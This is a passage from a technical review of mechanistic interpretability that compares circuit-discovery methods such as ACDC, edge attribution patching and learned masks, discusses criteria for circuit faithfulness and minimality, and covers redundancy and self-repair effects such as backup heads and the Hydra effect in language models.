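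The size of a circuit also depends on which images it has to handle. The filter conv5:9 in the penalised network responds both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned for each set of images separately, measuring disruption by the average change in activation divided by the average original activation, instead of by correlation. Pruning for the terriers gave a circuit that preserved the response to terriers at sizes where the response to cylinders had already broken down, and pruning for the cylinders gave the reverse. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. As a control, they split the mixed images at random into two halves and pruned for each half. These two circuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves, so the separation came from the difference between terriers and cylinders.

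Another filter, conv4:53, responds to concentric circles. A circuit pruned to preserve its response to one arc also handled arcs of other sizes but lost the response to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than 10% of their kernels. A researcher who tested only one angle would therefore report a higher compression ratio for this filter than one who tested whole circles.

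All of these are keep-only tests. Hamblin and colleagues did not test the network with a circuit removed, so their results don't show whether the other 12,851 kernels could also produce conv3:56's response.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to address that difficulty by testing a circuit in several ways at once. They studied a behaviour rather than an internal feature, namely how GPT-2 small completes the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. This task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of the resulting sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time.

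Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single word and the model gets some prompts wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small. This figure is lower, presumably because the right name has to rank above every other word, not only the other name.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that appear to do this. They traced the heads backwards from the output using *path patching*. This technique replaces a head's activation with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the output or the input of a particular later head. If the score difference drops sharply, the head contributes directly to that destination.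 The heads fall into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
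| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues also tested this account without ablating anything. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should make it favor the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model favored the wrong name in 23% of sentences, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

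The circuit includes only attention heads. GPT-2 also has a block of neurons, called an MLP, after each attention layer, and all of these blocks stayed on in every test of the circuit. Ablating all the MLPs except the first reduced the average score difference between the two names from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name scored higher on average. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLPs running, and the compression ratio of 5.5, which counts only heads, does not measure how much of the MLPs the task needs.

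### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit $C$ in a full model $M$. Here $F(C)$ is the average score difference with every head outside $C$ ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in a set $K$.

- **Faithfulness**: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness**: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$.
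- **Minimality**: for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some subset $K$ of the other heads for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

When the feature is the maximum of $u_1$ and $u_2$, the circuit $\{u_1\}$ passes the faithfulness test but fails the completeness test. Removing $K = \{u_1\}$ from the circuit leaves nothing, which gives 0, while removing it from the full network leaves $u_2$, which gives 1, so the difference is 1. The circuit $\{u_1, u_2\}$ passes the completeness test because its output still matches the full network's when either unit is removed from both.

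This larger circuit also passes the minimality test, although removing either unit alone changes nothing. For $u_1$, let $K = \{u_2\}$. With $u_2$ already removed, removing $u_1$ takes the feature from 1 to 0. The definition lets the researcher choose a set $K$ to remove first because otherwise every redundant unit would count as unnecessary. As a result, a minimal circuit in this sense can be larger than the smallest sufficient circuit, which here has one unit.

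Completeness is much harder to check than faithfulness, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and each one requires an average over many sentences for both the circuit and the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets. They drew some at random, removed each whole class of heads, and ran a greedy search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the mismatch.

The random subsets and the whole classes gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. Completeness has to hold for every subset, so by the formula the IOI circuit is incomplete. The greedy subsets mixed heads from several classes, such as one negative name mover, one induction head and both previous token heads. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these subsets, so it is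 unclear what the circuit lacks.

Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup and negative heads and some of the induction and duplicate token heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness and size alone, the naive circuit is better, with a compression ratio of about 11 instead of 5.5. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the full model held up much better than the naive circuit when both lost the same heads. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits did about equally badly, so the evidence that the larger circuit is more complete rests on the easier tests.

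In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences and searched for the circuit again at several stages. The model's average score difference rose to 26.83 after 100 passes through the data, and the new circuits kept at least 98% of the full model's score at every stage. The original heads remained central, and after 100 passes the original circuit on its own came within 0.41 of the new one. Chhabra and colleagues tested completeness only by removing whole classes of heads, a test that the original circuit had also passed. Their results therefore can't show whether a greedy search for subsets of heads would have found large mismatches in the new circuits as well.

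Minimality is easier to pass, since one suitable set $K$ for each head is enough. Wang and colleagues chose these sets by hand. With all four induction heads removed, the circuit scored 0.97, and restoring one of them, head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5), raised the score to 2.12, a clear contribution. The weakest case was backup head 11.9. With the other name movers and the negative heads already gone, removing it lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues accepted this change, about 1% of the full model's score, as non-trivial. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, passed because removing it raised the score, from 3.13 to 4.07 with the other negative head gone. The formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a head that harms performance can also count as necessary.

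### A circuit that passes and is still too large

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post by Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, showed that the formulas can give results at odds with their names. The main example is a model with three units that feed into a sum. Unit $A$ performs the task perfectly by itself. The other two always output −1 and +1, so they cancel out when both are present, but either one without the other ruins the answer. Under zero ablation, the performance $F$ is as follows.

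| Units left on | $F$ |
|---|---|
| $A$, −1, +1 (the full model) | 1 |
| $A$, −1 | 0 |
| $A$, +1 | 0 |
| $A$ | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0 |
| −1 alone, +1 alone, or none | 0 |

The full model, treated as the circuit, is faithful because it matches itself exactly. It is complete because removing any $K$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the same units. All three units also pass the minimality test with $K$ empty, since removing any one of them ($A$, −1 or +1) takes the score from 1 to 0.

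The circuit that contains only $A$ scores 1, so it is faithful. It is also complete, because it matches the model for both possible subsets $K$. When $K$ is empty, both score 1. When $K = \{A\}$, both score 0, because the circuit has no units left and the model's remaining −1 and +1 cancel out. The circuit is minimal because removing $A$ lowers its score from 1 to 0. Both circuits therefore meet all three criteria, although one is three times the size of the other and includes two units that cancel out.

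The test fails because it removes the final unit $v$ alone and doesn't check whether a *group* of units could be removed without loss. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality score should cover every subset of units rather than every single unit, and later work has developed stricter definitions of this kind.

The completeness test gives a misleading result in the same example. The circuit of $A$ and +1 scores 0 while the full model scores 1, so it fails the test when $K$ is empty, the case in which completeness is the same as faithfulness. Removing +1 leaves $A$, which passes, so the "incomplete" circuit becomes complete by losing a part. Niels and Iván object that researchers can't tell from a poor completeness score whether a circuit is missing components or has extra ones.

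The result of the minimality test can also depend on how the model is divided into units, and a finer division can unexpectedly hide unnecessary parts. If a researcher treats −1 and +1 as a single unit $O$, then $O$ always outputs 0. Removing it never changes the score, whatever else is missing, so the full model fails the test. If $O$ is split back into its two halves, the full model passes again, although the computation is the same.

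Niels and Iván also describe a finer division meant to have the opposite effect. They insert a unit Σ that adds −1 and +1 before the total reaches $A$'s output, and they argue that Σ fails the test because removing it from the intact model changes nothing. But the formula also allows Σ to be tested after other units have been removed. If $K$ contains only +1, removing $K$ lowers the model's score to 0 because Σ sends on an uncancelled −1. Removing Σ as well blocks the −1 and returns the score to 1. This change of 1 means that Σ passes the test, so the full model still counts as minimal.

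The argument so far assumes zero ablation, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. The example fails under mean ablation because a constant unit equals its mean, so ablating it changes nothing and neither constant unit passes the minimality test. But the problem returns if the two units vary from input to input and always cancel, with outputs such as $r(x)$ and $-r(x)$. Replacing one of them with its mean leaves the other's variation uncancelled, which can make the answer wrong. Replacing both leaves two constants that add up to zero, so the full model and the circuit of $A$ alone again pass all three tests.

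## Automated searches for the smallest circuit, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most later searches use the same kind of graph, whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if a head's three inputs count separately. To ablate an edge, the search gives the later component the value that the earlier one produced on a corrupted input.

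### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' method, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the full graph $G$ and visits the components in order from output to input. At each component it tries cutting every incoming edge in turn. If $H$ is the graph left so far, ACDC cuts edge $e$ permanently when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \varepsilon$$

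$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and is 0 when they match. If cutting an edge raises the divergence by $\varepsilon$ or more, ACDC restores that edge. The edges left after one pass form the circuit.

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this behaviour, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, a compression ratio of about 470. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

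The threshold $\varepsilon$ limits how much a single cut can increase the divergence, whereas the tolerance $\tau$ limits the total loss of faithfulness. The final divergence is the sum of the changes from all the cuts. With nearly 32,000 cuts and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold alone would allow a total of about 320, which is far too high to guarantee any resemblance to the full model. Most cuts increase the divergence by much less than $\varepsilon$, but the researcher still has to measure the finished circuit to find out which tolerance it meets.

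ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model once for each edge it tests. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) needed about 3,400 to 20,000 runs per behaviour on GPT-2 small.

ACDC removes redundant components, as does any search that selects only for faithfulness and small size. If a feature is the maximum of two units that always have equal values, ACDC cuts whichever unit it tests first and keeps the other. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, changing the order in which ACDC tested a component's inputs changed the result. ACDC also tends to miss components that harm performance. It failed to recover the negative name movers in the Mary-and-John circuit when it optimised the score difference between the two names, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

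ACDC can also keep more units than necessary. In Niels and Iván's three-unit model, it keeps the −1 and +1 units because removing either one by itself ruins the answer, even though unit $A$ alone is enough. The size of the circuit it returns is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that is equally faithful.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of cutting each edge instead of trying it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score for an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

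$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} \right|_{x_v = x_v^{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $x_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean input, $x_u'$ is its output on the corrupted input, and $m$ is the metric. The product estimates how far the metric would fall if $v$ received the corrupted output of $u$. Hamblin and colleagues' ActGrad score uses the same idea, but with zero in place of the corrupted value. One forward and one backward pass score every edge, and the researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges or adds them greedily by score.

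EAP's estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a feature equals $\min(1, 2u)$, where $u$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating $u$ takes the feature from 1 to 0, but the slope at $u = 1$ is zero, so EAP gives this essential unit a score of 0.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over $m_s$ points between the corrupted and clean values:

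$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{1}{m_s} \sum_{k=1}^{m_s} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} \right|_{x_v = x_v' + \frac{k}{m_s}(x_v^{\text{clean}} - x_v')}$$

With five points, the slope in the example is 2 at $u = 0.2$ and $u = 0.4$, and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Using five points takes about five times as much computation as EAP.

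Like Hamblin and colleagues' saliency scores, both methods score each edge with the rest of the network intact, so even perfect estimates can produce the wrong circuit. Suppose a feature is the maximum of two units that have equal values. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so both rank last, and keeping only the top of the ranking loses the feature. ACDC keeps one of the two because it measures again after every cut.

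### Learning a mask

A third family of methods gives each edge $e$ a dial $z_e$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its clean value, at 0 the corrupted value, and in between a mixture. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the dials together. In its general form, the objective is

$$\min_z \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, M_z) + \lambda \sum_e z_e$$

The first term keeps the masked model $M_z$ close to the full model $M$, and the second adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every edge kept. At the end, the mask values become 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a mask over edges in this way. Subnetwork Probing, an older method, learns a mask over larger components or weights.

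Gradient descent adjusts all the mask's values at once, so it can in principle remove both units in Niels and Iván's example. Turning the −1 and +1 units down by equal amounts keeps their sum at 0 and lowers the penalty.

Mask methods need a separate training run for each behaviour and each value of $\lambda$. Mueller and colleagues found that one such method, Li and Janson's Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), needed too much memory to run on their larger models. A mask can also miss needed edges. The penalty removes any edge whose contribution is worth less than $\lambda$, including spare copies. Setting the mask values to 0 or 1 can then delete an edge whose partial signal the masked model was using.

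A mask that matches the model's output may not correspond to anything the model learned. Conmy and colleagues tested this by running the searches on a network whose trained weights they had reset. Subnetwork Probing had some success in finding a subgraph that matched even this network's output, which suggests that it is more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist.

### How the methods compare

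In the MIB benchmark, the score that penalises any departure from the full model is the circuit-model distance:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)| \, dk$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges. A score of 0 is perfect. The table gives some of Mueller and colleagues' results. The multiple-choice task asks the colour of an object that the prompt has just described, and the science questions are the harder set of a school-level test. A dash means that the method was too expensive to run.

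| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ablating each edge individually | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Gradient scores for whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

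EAP-IG did best on average. Measuring each edge's effect exactly often did worse than estimating it. This may be partly because the exact method is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. The rest of the gap may come from testing edges individually, though the gradient methods share that weakness.

They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check whether each method ranked the right edges highly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, one version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and the exact method scored 0.28.

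CMD is a weak measure of the *smallest* adequate circuit, because it weights each size in proportion to the fraction of edges. The random scores illustrate this. A method whose faithfulness stayed at zero until it had more than half the edges would score about 0.75, since sizes above 50% make up half the area. At small sizes, a method that is perfect from 0.1% of the edges and one that recovers nothing until it has 1% differ by only 0.0065 on MIB's ten sizes. In GPT-2 small, that is the difference between a circuit of 32 edges and one of 320.

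ACDC is also absent from this comparison. Khadka compared ACDC with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small at a fixed faithfulness target of at least 0.9. Khadka measures faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to the divergence with every edge cut.

| Behaviour | ACDC, edges | ACDC, model runs | EAP-IG, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number above the first year | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
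| Last letter of an acronym | 103 | 3,401 | 100 |
| Mary-and-John | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Argument name in a Python docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | over 3,000 |
| Capital of a country | target not reached | 5,171 | over 3,000 |

ACDC and EAP-IG agree when a behaviour depends on a few strong edges, but otherwise EAP-IG can need many times more edges than ACDC. ACDC found 108 edges that were enough for the syllogism, so EAP-IG's failure there does not mean that the behaviour needs thousands. The sizes are approximate because Khadka tried only three ACDC thresholds and used 20 pairs of examples per behaviour.

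Khadka's own method suggests that gradient scores underrate some edges that contribute to faithfulness. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes edges from the 3,000 with the highest EAP-IG scores. Its circuits were larger than ACDC's on nine of ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

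Later work on MIB has mostly tried to make the scores more reliable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, singles out two strategies: combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions are unstable. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is now the best attribution method on MIB. RelP computes gradients through a copy of the network in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in their experiments.

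### Reading a size off a curve

With any of these methods, researchers measure a circuit's size by running the search at several budgets or thresholds and plotting faithfulness against the number of units kept. The minimal circuit size is the smallest number of units at which faithfulness reaches $1 - \tau$.

The size of the smallest circuit can depend heavily on the faithfulness threshold. In the hypothetical network with 100 units, all with activation 1, suppose the feature is $0.85\,u_1$ plus $0.15$ times the mean of the other 99 units. Under zero ablation, $u_1$ alone gives a faithfulness of 0.85, and each further unit adds about 0.0015.

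| Tolerance | Minimal circuit size | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 34 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 67 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 94 | 1.1 |

A researcher could accurately report that this feature depends on one unit or on 94. The steep start of the curve shows that one unit dominates, and the long tail shows that the remaining 15% is spread across many others. Reporting only one circuit size would leave out one of these facts.

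The same problem arises in real results. In Khadka's experiments, ACDC's best circuit for the capitals of countries had 113 edges, about as many as the acronym and syllogism circuits. But its faithfulness was only 0.72, which puts it at a different point on the curve, so the sizes are not comparable.

A curve can also fall as the circuit grows. Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit came closer to the full model than their 26-head circuit, partly because the larger one includes heads that lower the correct name's score. When a curve crosses the tolerance line more than once, the first crossing gives the smallest circuit that passes, but a larger circuit containing it may fail.

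### Removal curves answer a different question

Researchers can also plot the remaining score as more units are *removed*. Xu (2026) did this in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", the model should predict "B". Xu measured how strongly each attention head attends to the earlier B, then zeroed every head above a cutoff and lowered the cutoff in steps.

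In OLMo 1B, a language model with a billion weights, zeroing the two most selective heads cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, and zeroing more heads made almost no difference. However, the model barely showed the ability on this test even before the ablation. Xu used 2,000 sequences built around random words, so the model got 20 right before the ablation and one right after it. The drop is probably not just noise, because zeroing random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 0.75% or higher in every draw that Xu reports. Xu also checked the effect on ordinary text, but in other models.

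The curve does not show that two heads are enough to perform induction. Xu did not run a keep-only test, and results from another model, Pythia 1B, suggest that such a small set would fail. In Pythia 1B, zeroing three induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and zeroing eight other heads, which attend to the previous word, lowered it to zero. Induction heads use information from previous-word heads, so the behaviour depends on both, just as the product of two units depends on both units.

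By contrast, Khadka left induction out of the work on GPT-2 small because finding a faithful circuit would have meant starting from about 16,000 of the 32,000 edges, as ranked by EAP-IG. The model, units and method all differ from Xu's, and a better ranking might need far fewer edges. The two figures also measure different things, since Xu's two heads are the smallest set in the sweep whose removal destroyed the behaviour, while Khadka's 16,000 edges are a pool large enough to preserve it.

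### Heads, edges, neurons and learned features

A circuit's size also depends on what the researcher counts. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the Mary-and-John circuit, which gives a compression ratio of about 31. The two ways of counting heads give ratios of 5.5 and 91.

Mueller and colleagues compare circuits made of different units by converting their sizes to edges. A component counts as all its outgoing edges, and one of its $d$ neurons counts as $1/d$ of them. Whole components score badly on MIB partly because each one uses up a large share of the budget. The conversion is reasonable, but it relies on the assumption that a neuron matters in proportion to its share of the component.

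Many researchers have assumed neurons are the wrong unit, because a single concept may be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used these features as circuit nodes and plotted faithfulness against the number of nodes. Their subject-verb agreement tasks, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents", have become a standard test of which unit gives the smallest circuit.

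Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons do as well as the learned features. Earlier comparisons had defined a neuron as one coordinate of the MLP's output. Circuits of the MLP's inner activations, which its last weight matrix mixes to produce that output, were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear step to each inner activation separately, which makes individual activations more likely to have a meaning. The last matrix then mixes them, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to individual output coordinates.

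With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Switching to RelP removed this difference. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, averaged over four kinds of sentence, and removing them did almost as much damage as ablating every candidate. The results therefore depended on both the unit and the search method, and earlier researchers who found large neuron circuits could have blamed the neurons for a weakness in the attribution scores.

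Another disadvantage of learned features is that an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations imperfectly, and the difference, called the error term, can affect the behaviour. Arora and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues in letting a circuit include this error term as a node. A feature circuit can therefore include a node that nobody can interpret, and a reader cannot tell from the node count whether it does.

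Two hundred neurons is a small number of nodes, but a behaviour that involves few neurons can still depend on many connections. The candidates in this test were MLP neurons, so the attention heads apparently kept running, just as the MLPs did in Wang and colleagues' tests. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

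### Compressing a structure from scGPT

Compression can also mean taking out part of a network and building something small from it. scGPT is a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, found that its weights contain information about how blood stem cells develop into mature cell types, and asked how much of the model is needed to hold this information.

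Kendiukhov scanned all 96 attention heads, taking a weight matrix from each and applying it directly to the cell data without running the rest of the model. A small trained network, the adaptor, then mapped the result to ten dimensions. Kendiukhov tested whether distances between cell types in this space matched their known distances in development. The best head, L2H5, reached a correlation of 0.634 on new data, after correction for donor and tissue. Versions that pooled several heads scored between 0.605 and 0.632.

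The next steps shrank the extracted matrices and tested each version on eight measures of how well it classified cells.

| Version | Size | Measures significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Three pooled matrices | 17.5 MB | reference |
| L2H5 alone | 5.9 MB | 0 of 8 |
| L2H5, reduced to 64 factors | 0.73 MB | 5 of 8 |
| L2H5, reduced to 32 factors | 0.37 MB | 6 of 8 |
| 16 factors, with 60 input and 60 output genes each | 0.12 MB | 7 of 8 |

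The results resemble a size curve, with L2H5 as the smallest adequate circuit and a compression ratio of 96, but this is not a plain ablation test because Kendiukhov retrained the adaptor and the classifiers that read its output at every stage. The new adaptor could learn to make up for what the compression removed, as Meyes and colleagues' damaged networks did. The experiment shows that one head's weights contain enough information for a newly trained adaptor and classifiers to do about as well, but not that scGPT itself could represent blood development with the other 95 heads off. Even with retraining, when three dimensions were used instead of ten, L2H5 was much worse than a pooled version at telling two kinds of T cell apart.

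In a part of the study closer to an ordinary removal test, Kendiukhov took the version with 64 factors, kept its classifiers fixed and removed one factor at a time. Four factors accounted for 66.2% of the total damage, but keeping only those four made all eight measures significantly worse. For the two kinds of T cell, the score fell from 0.846 to 0.699. That is 83% of the original score but only about 58% of the performance above chance, which is 0.5 on this scale.

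## Why removing a working circuit can change little: redundancy and self-repair, 2022 to 2026

In scGPT, removing four factors caused most of the damage, but keeping only those four was not enough. Researchers also find the opposite result, where a circuit can produce a behaviour by itself but removing it disrupts the network little. The replacement value can cause this, for instance by carrying information that the test should remove. A small disruption can also be an accurate measurement if the network contains spare copies of what the circuit computes, or if later components offset the loss.

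### The backup heads of GPT-2

Ablating the three name mover heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences only partly removes GPT-2 small's ability to answer, because eight backup heads copy the name instead and the two negative name movers lower the name's score less than before. The 13-head circuit omits these backup heads, although it matched the full model more closely.

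The label "backup" fits these heads only on one kind of sentence. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) saw them copy names in more varied text with nothing ablated. They also gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, without what the layers in between would have added. The backup heads then began to copy the name in the Mary-and-John sentences too. Both kinds of head therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which something in the layers between them normally cancels before it reaches the backup heads.

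Rushing and Nanda credit McDougall and colleagues with part of the explanation, which is that one head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. With the name movers off, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so this head suppresses that word less.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with seven billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

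A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top word. Every layer adds its output to a running total that the model converts into scores at the end, so a researcher can calculate each layer's share from the intact run. The *total effect* is the change in the score when the researcher ablates the layer and lets the later layers recompute. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers, which is surprising because losing a layer should also harm the later layers that use its output. The two measures were poorly correlated except near the end of the network.

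To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect, ablated one layer by replacing its outputs with those from 15 other prompts, and recorded the direct effects again. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Several late MLPs, which lower the top word's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

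Adding up all these changes gives the compensation for ablating layer $m$:

$$\text{CE}(m) = \sum_{l} \left[ \text{DE}_{\text{ablated}}(l) - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}}(l) \right]$$

where $l$ runs over the attention layers and MLPs downstream of the ablation. At layer 23, a straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the loss it makes good. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. The repair was incomplete on average at every layer past the thirteenth.

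The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in early layers, other attention layers supplied much of it. After ablation at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs suppressing the top word less, so the comparison to growing new heads fits that layer poorly.

McGrath and colleagues use two formulas to show why this difference matters. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component that normally equals the input $u$, and $f$ is a later component that can depend on $x$.

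- With *erasure*, $f = -x$. The output is 0 whether or not $x$ is there.
- With *self-repair*, $f = 0$ while $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. The output is $u$ whether or not $x$ is there.

Removing $x$ has no effect in either case. Under erasure, this result correctly shows that $x$ adds nothing to the output, because $f$ always cancels it. Under self-repair, the removal test fails to detect that $x$ produces the whole output in the intact network.

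Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

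### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads instead, on text from the models' general training data, with up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

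Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating many later-layer heads in several model families, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any one prediction. Sometimes changes downstream of the head more than offset the loss, so the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablating the head there. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

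Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The remaining candidate was *LayerNorm*, the step that rescales the running total before the model converts it into scores. It divides by a factor $S$ proportional to the total's length. If ablation changes this factor to $S'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

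Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation shortens the running total so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because they had to cap the ratio for each token to limit extreme values.

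The other mechanism they identified is anti-erasure, their term for a weakening of suppression. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, the head's net effect is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least a tenth of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

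Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, *iterative inference*. The running total may approximate the answer, with each layer correcting whatever error remains, so several heads could do the same job and the earliest usually does it. The backup heads fit this explanation, but induction heads and previous-word heads do not, since they showed no obvious self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call that evidence anecdotal.

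### Treating an ablation as a dose

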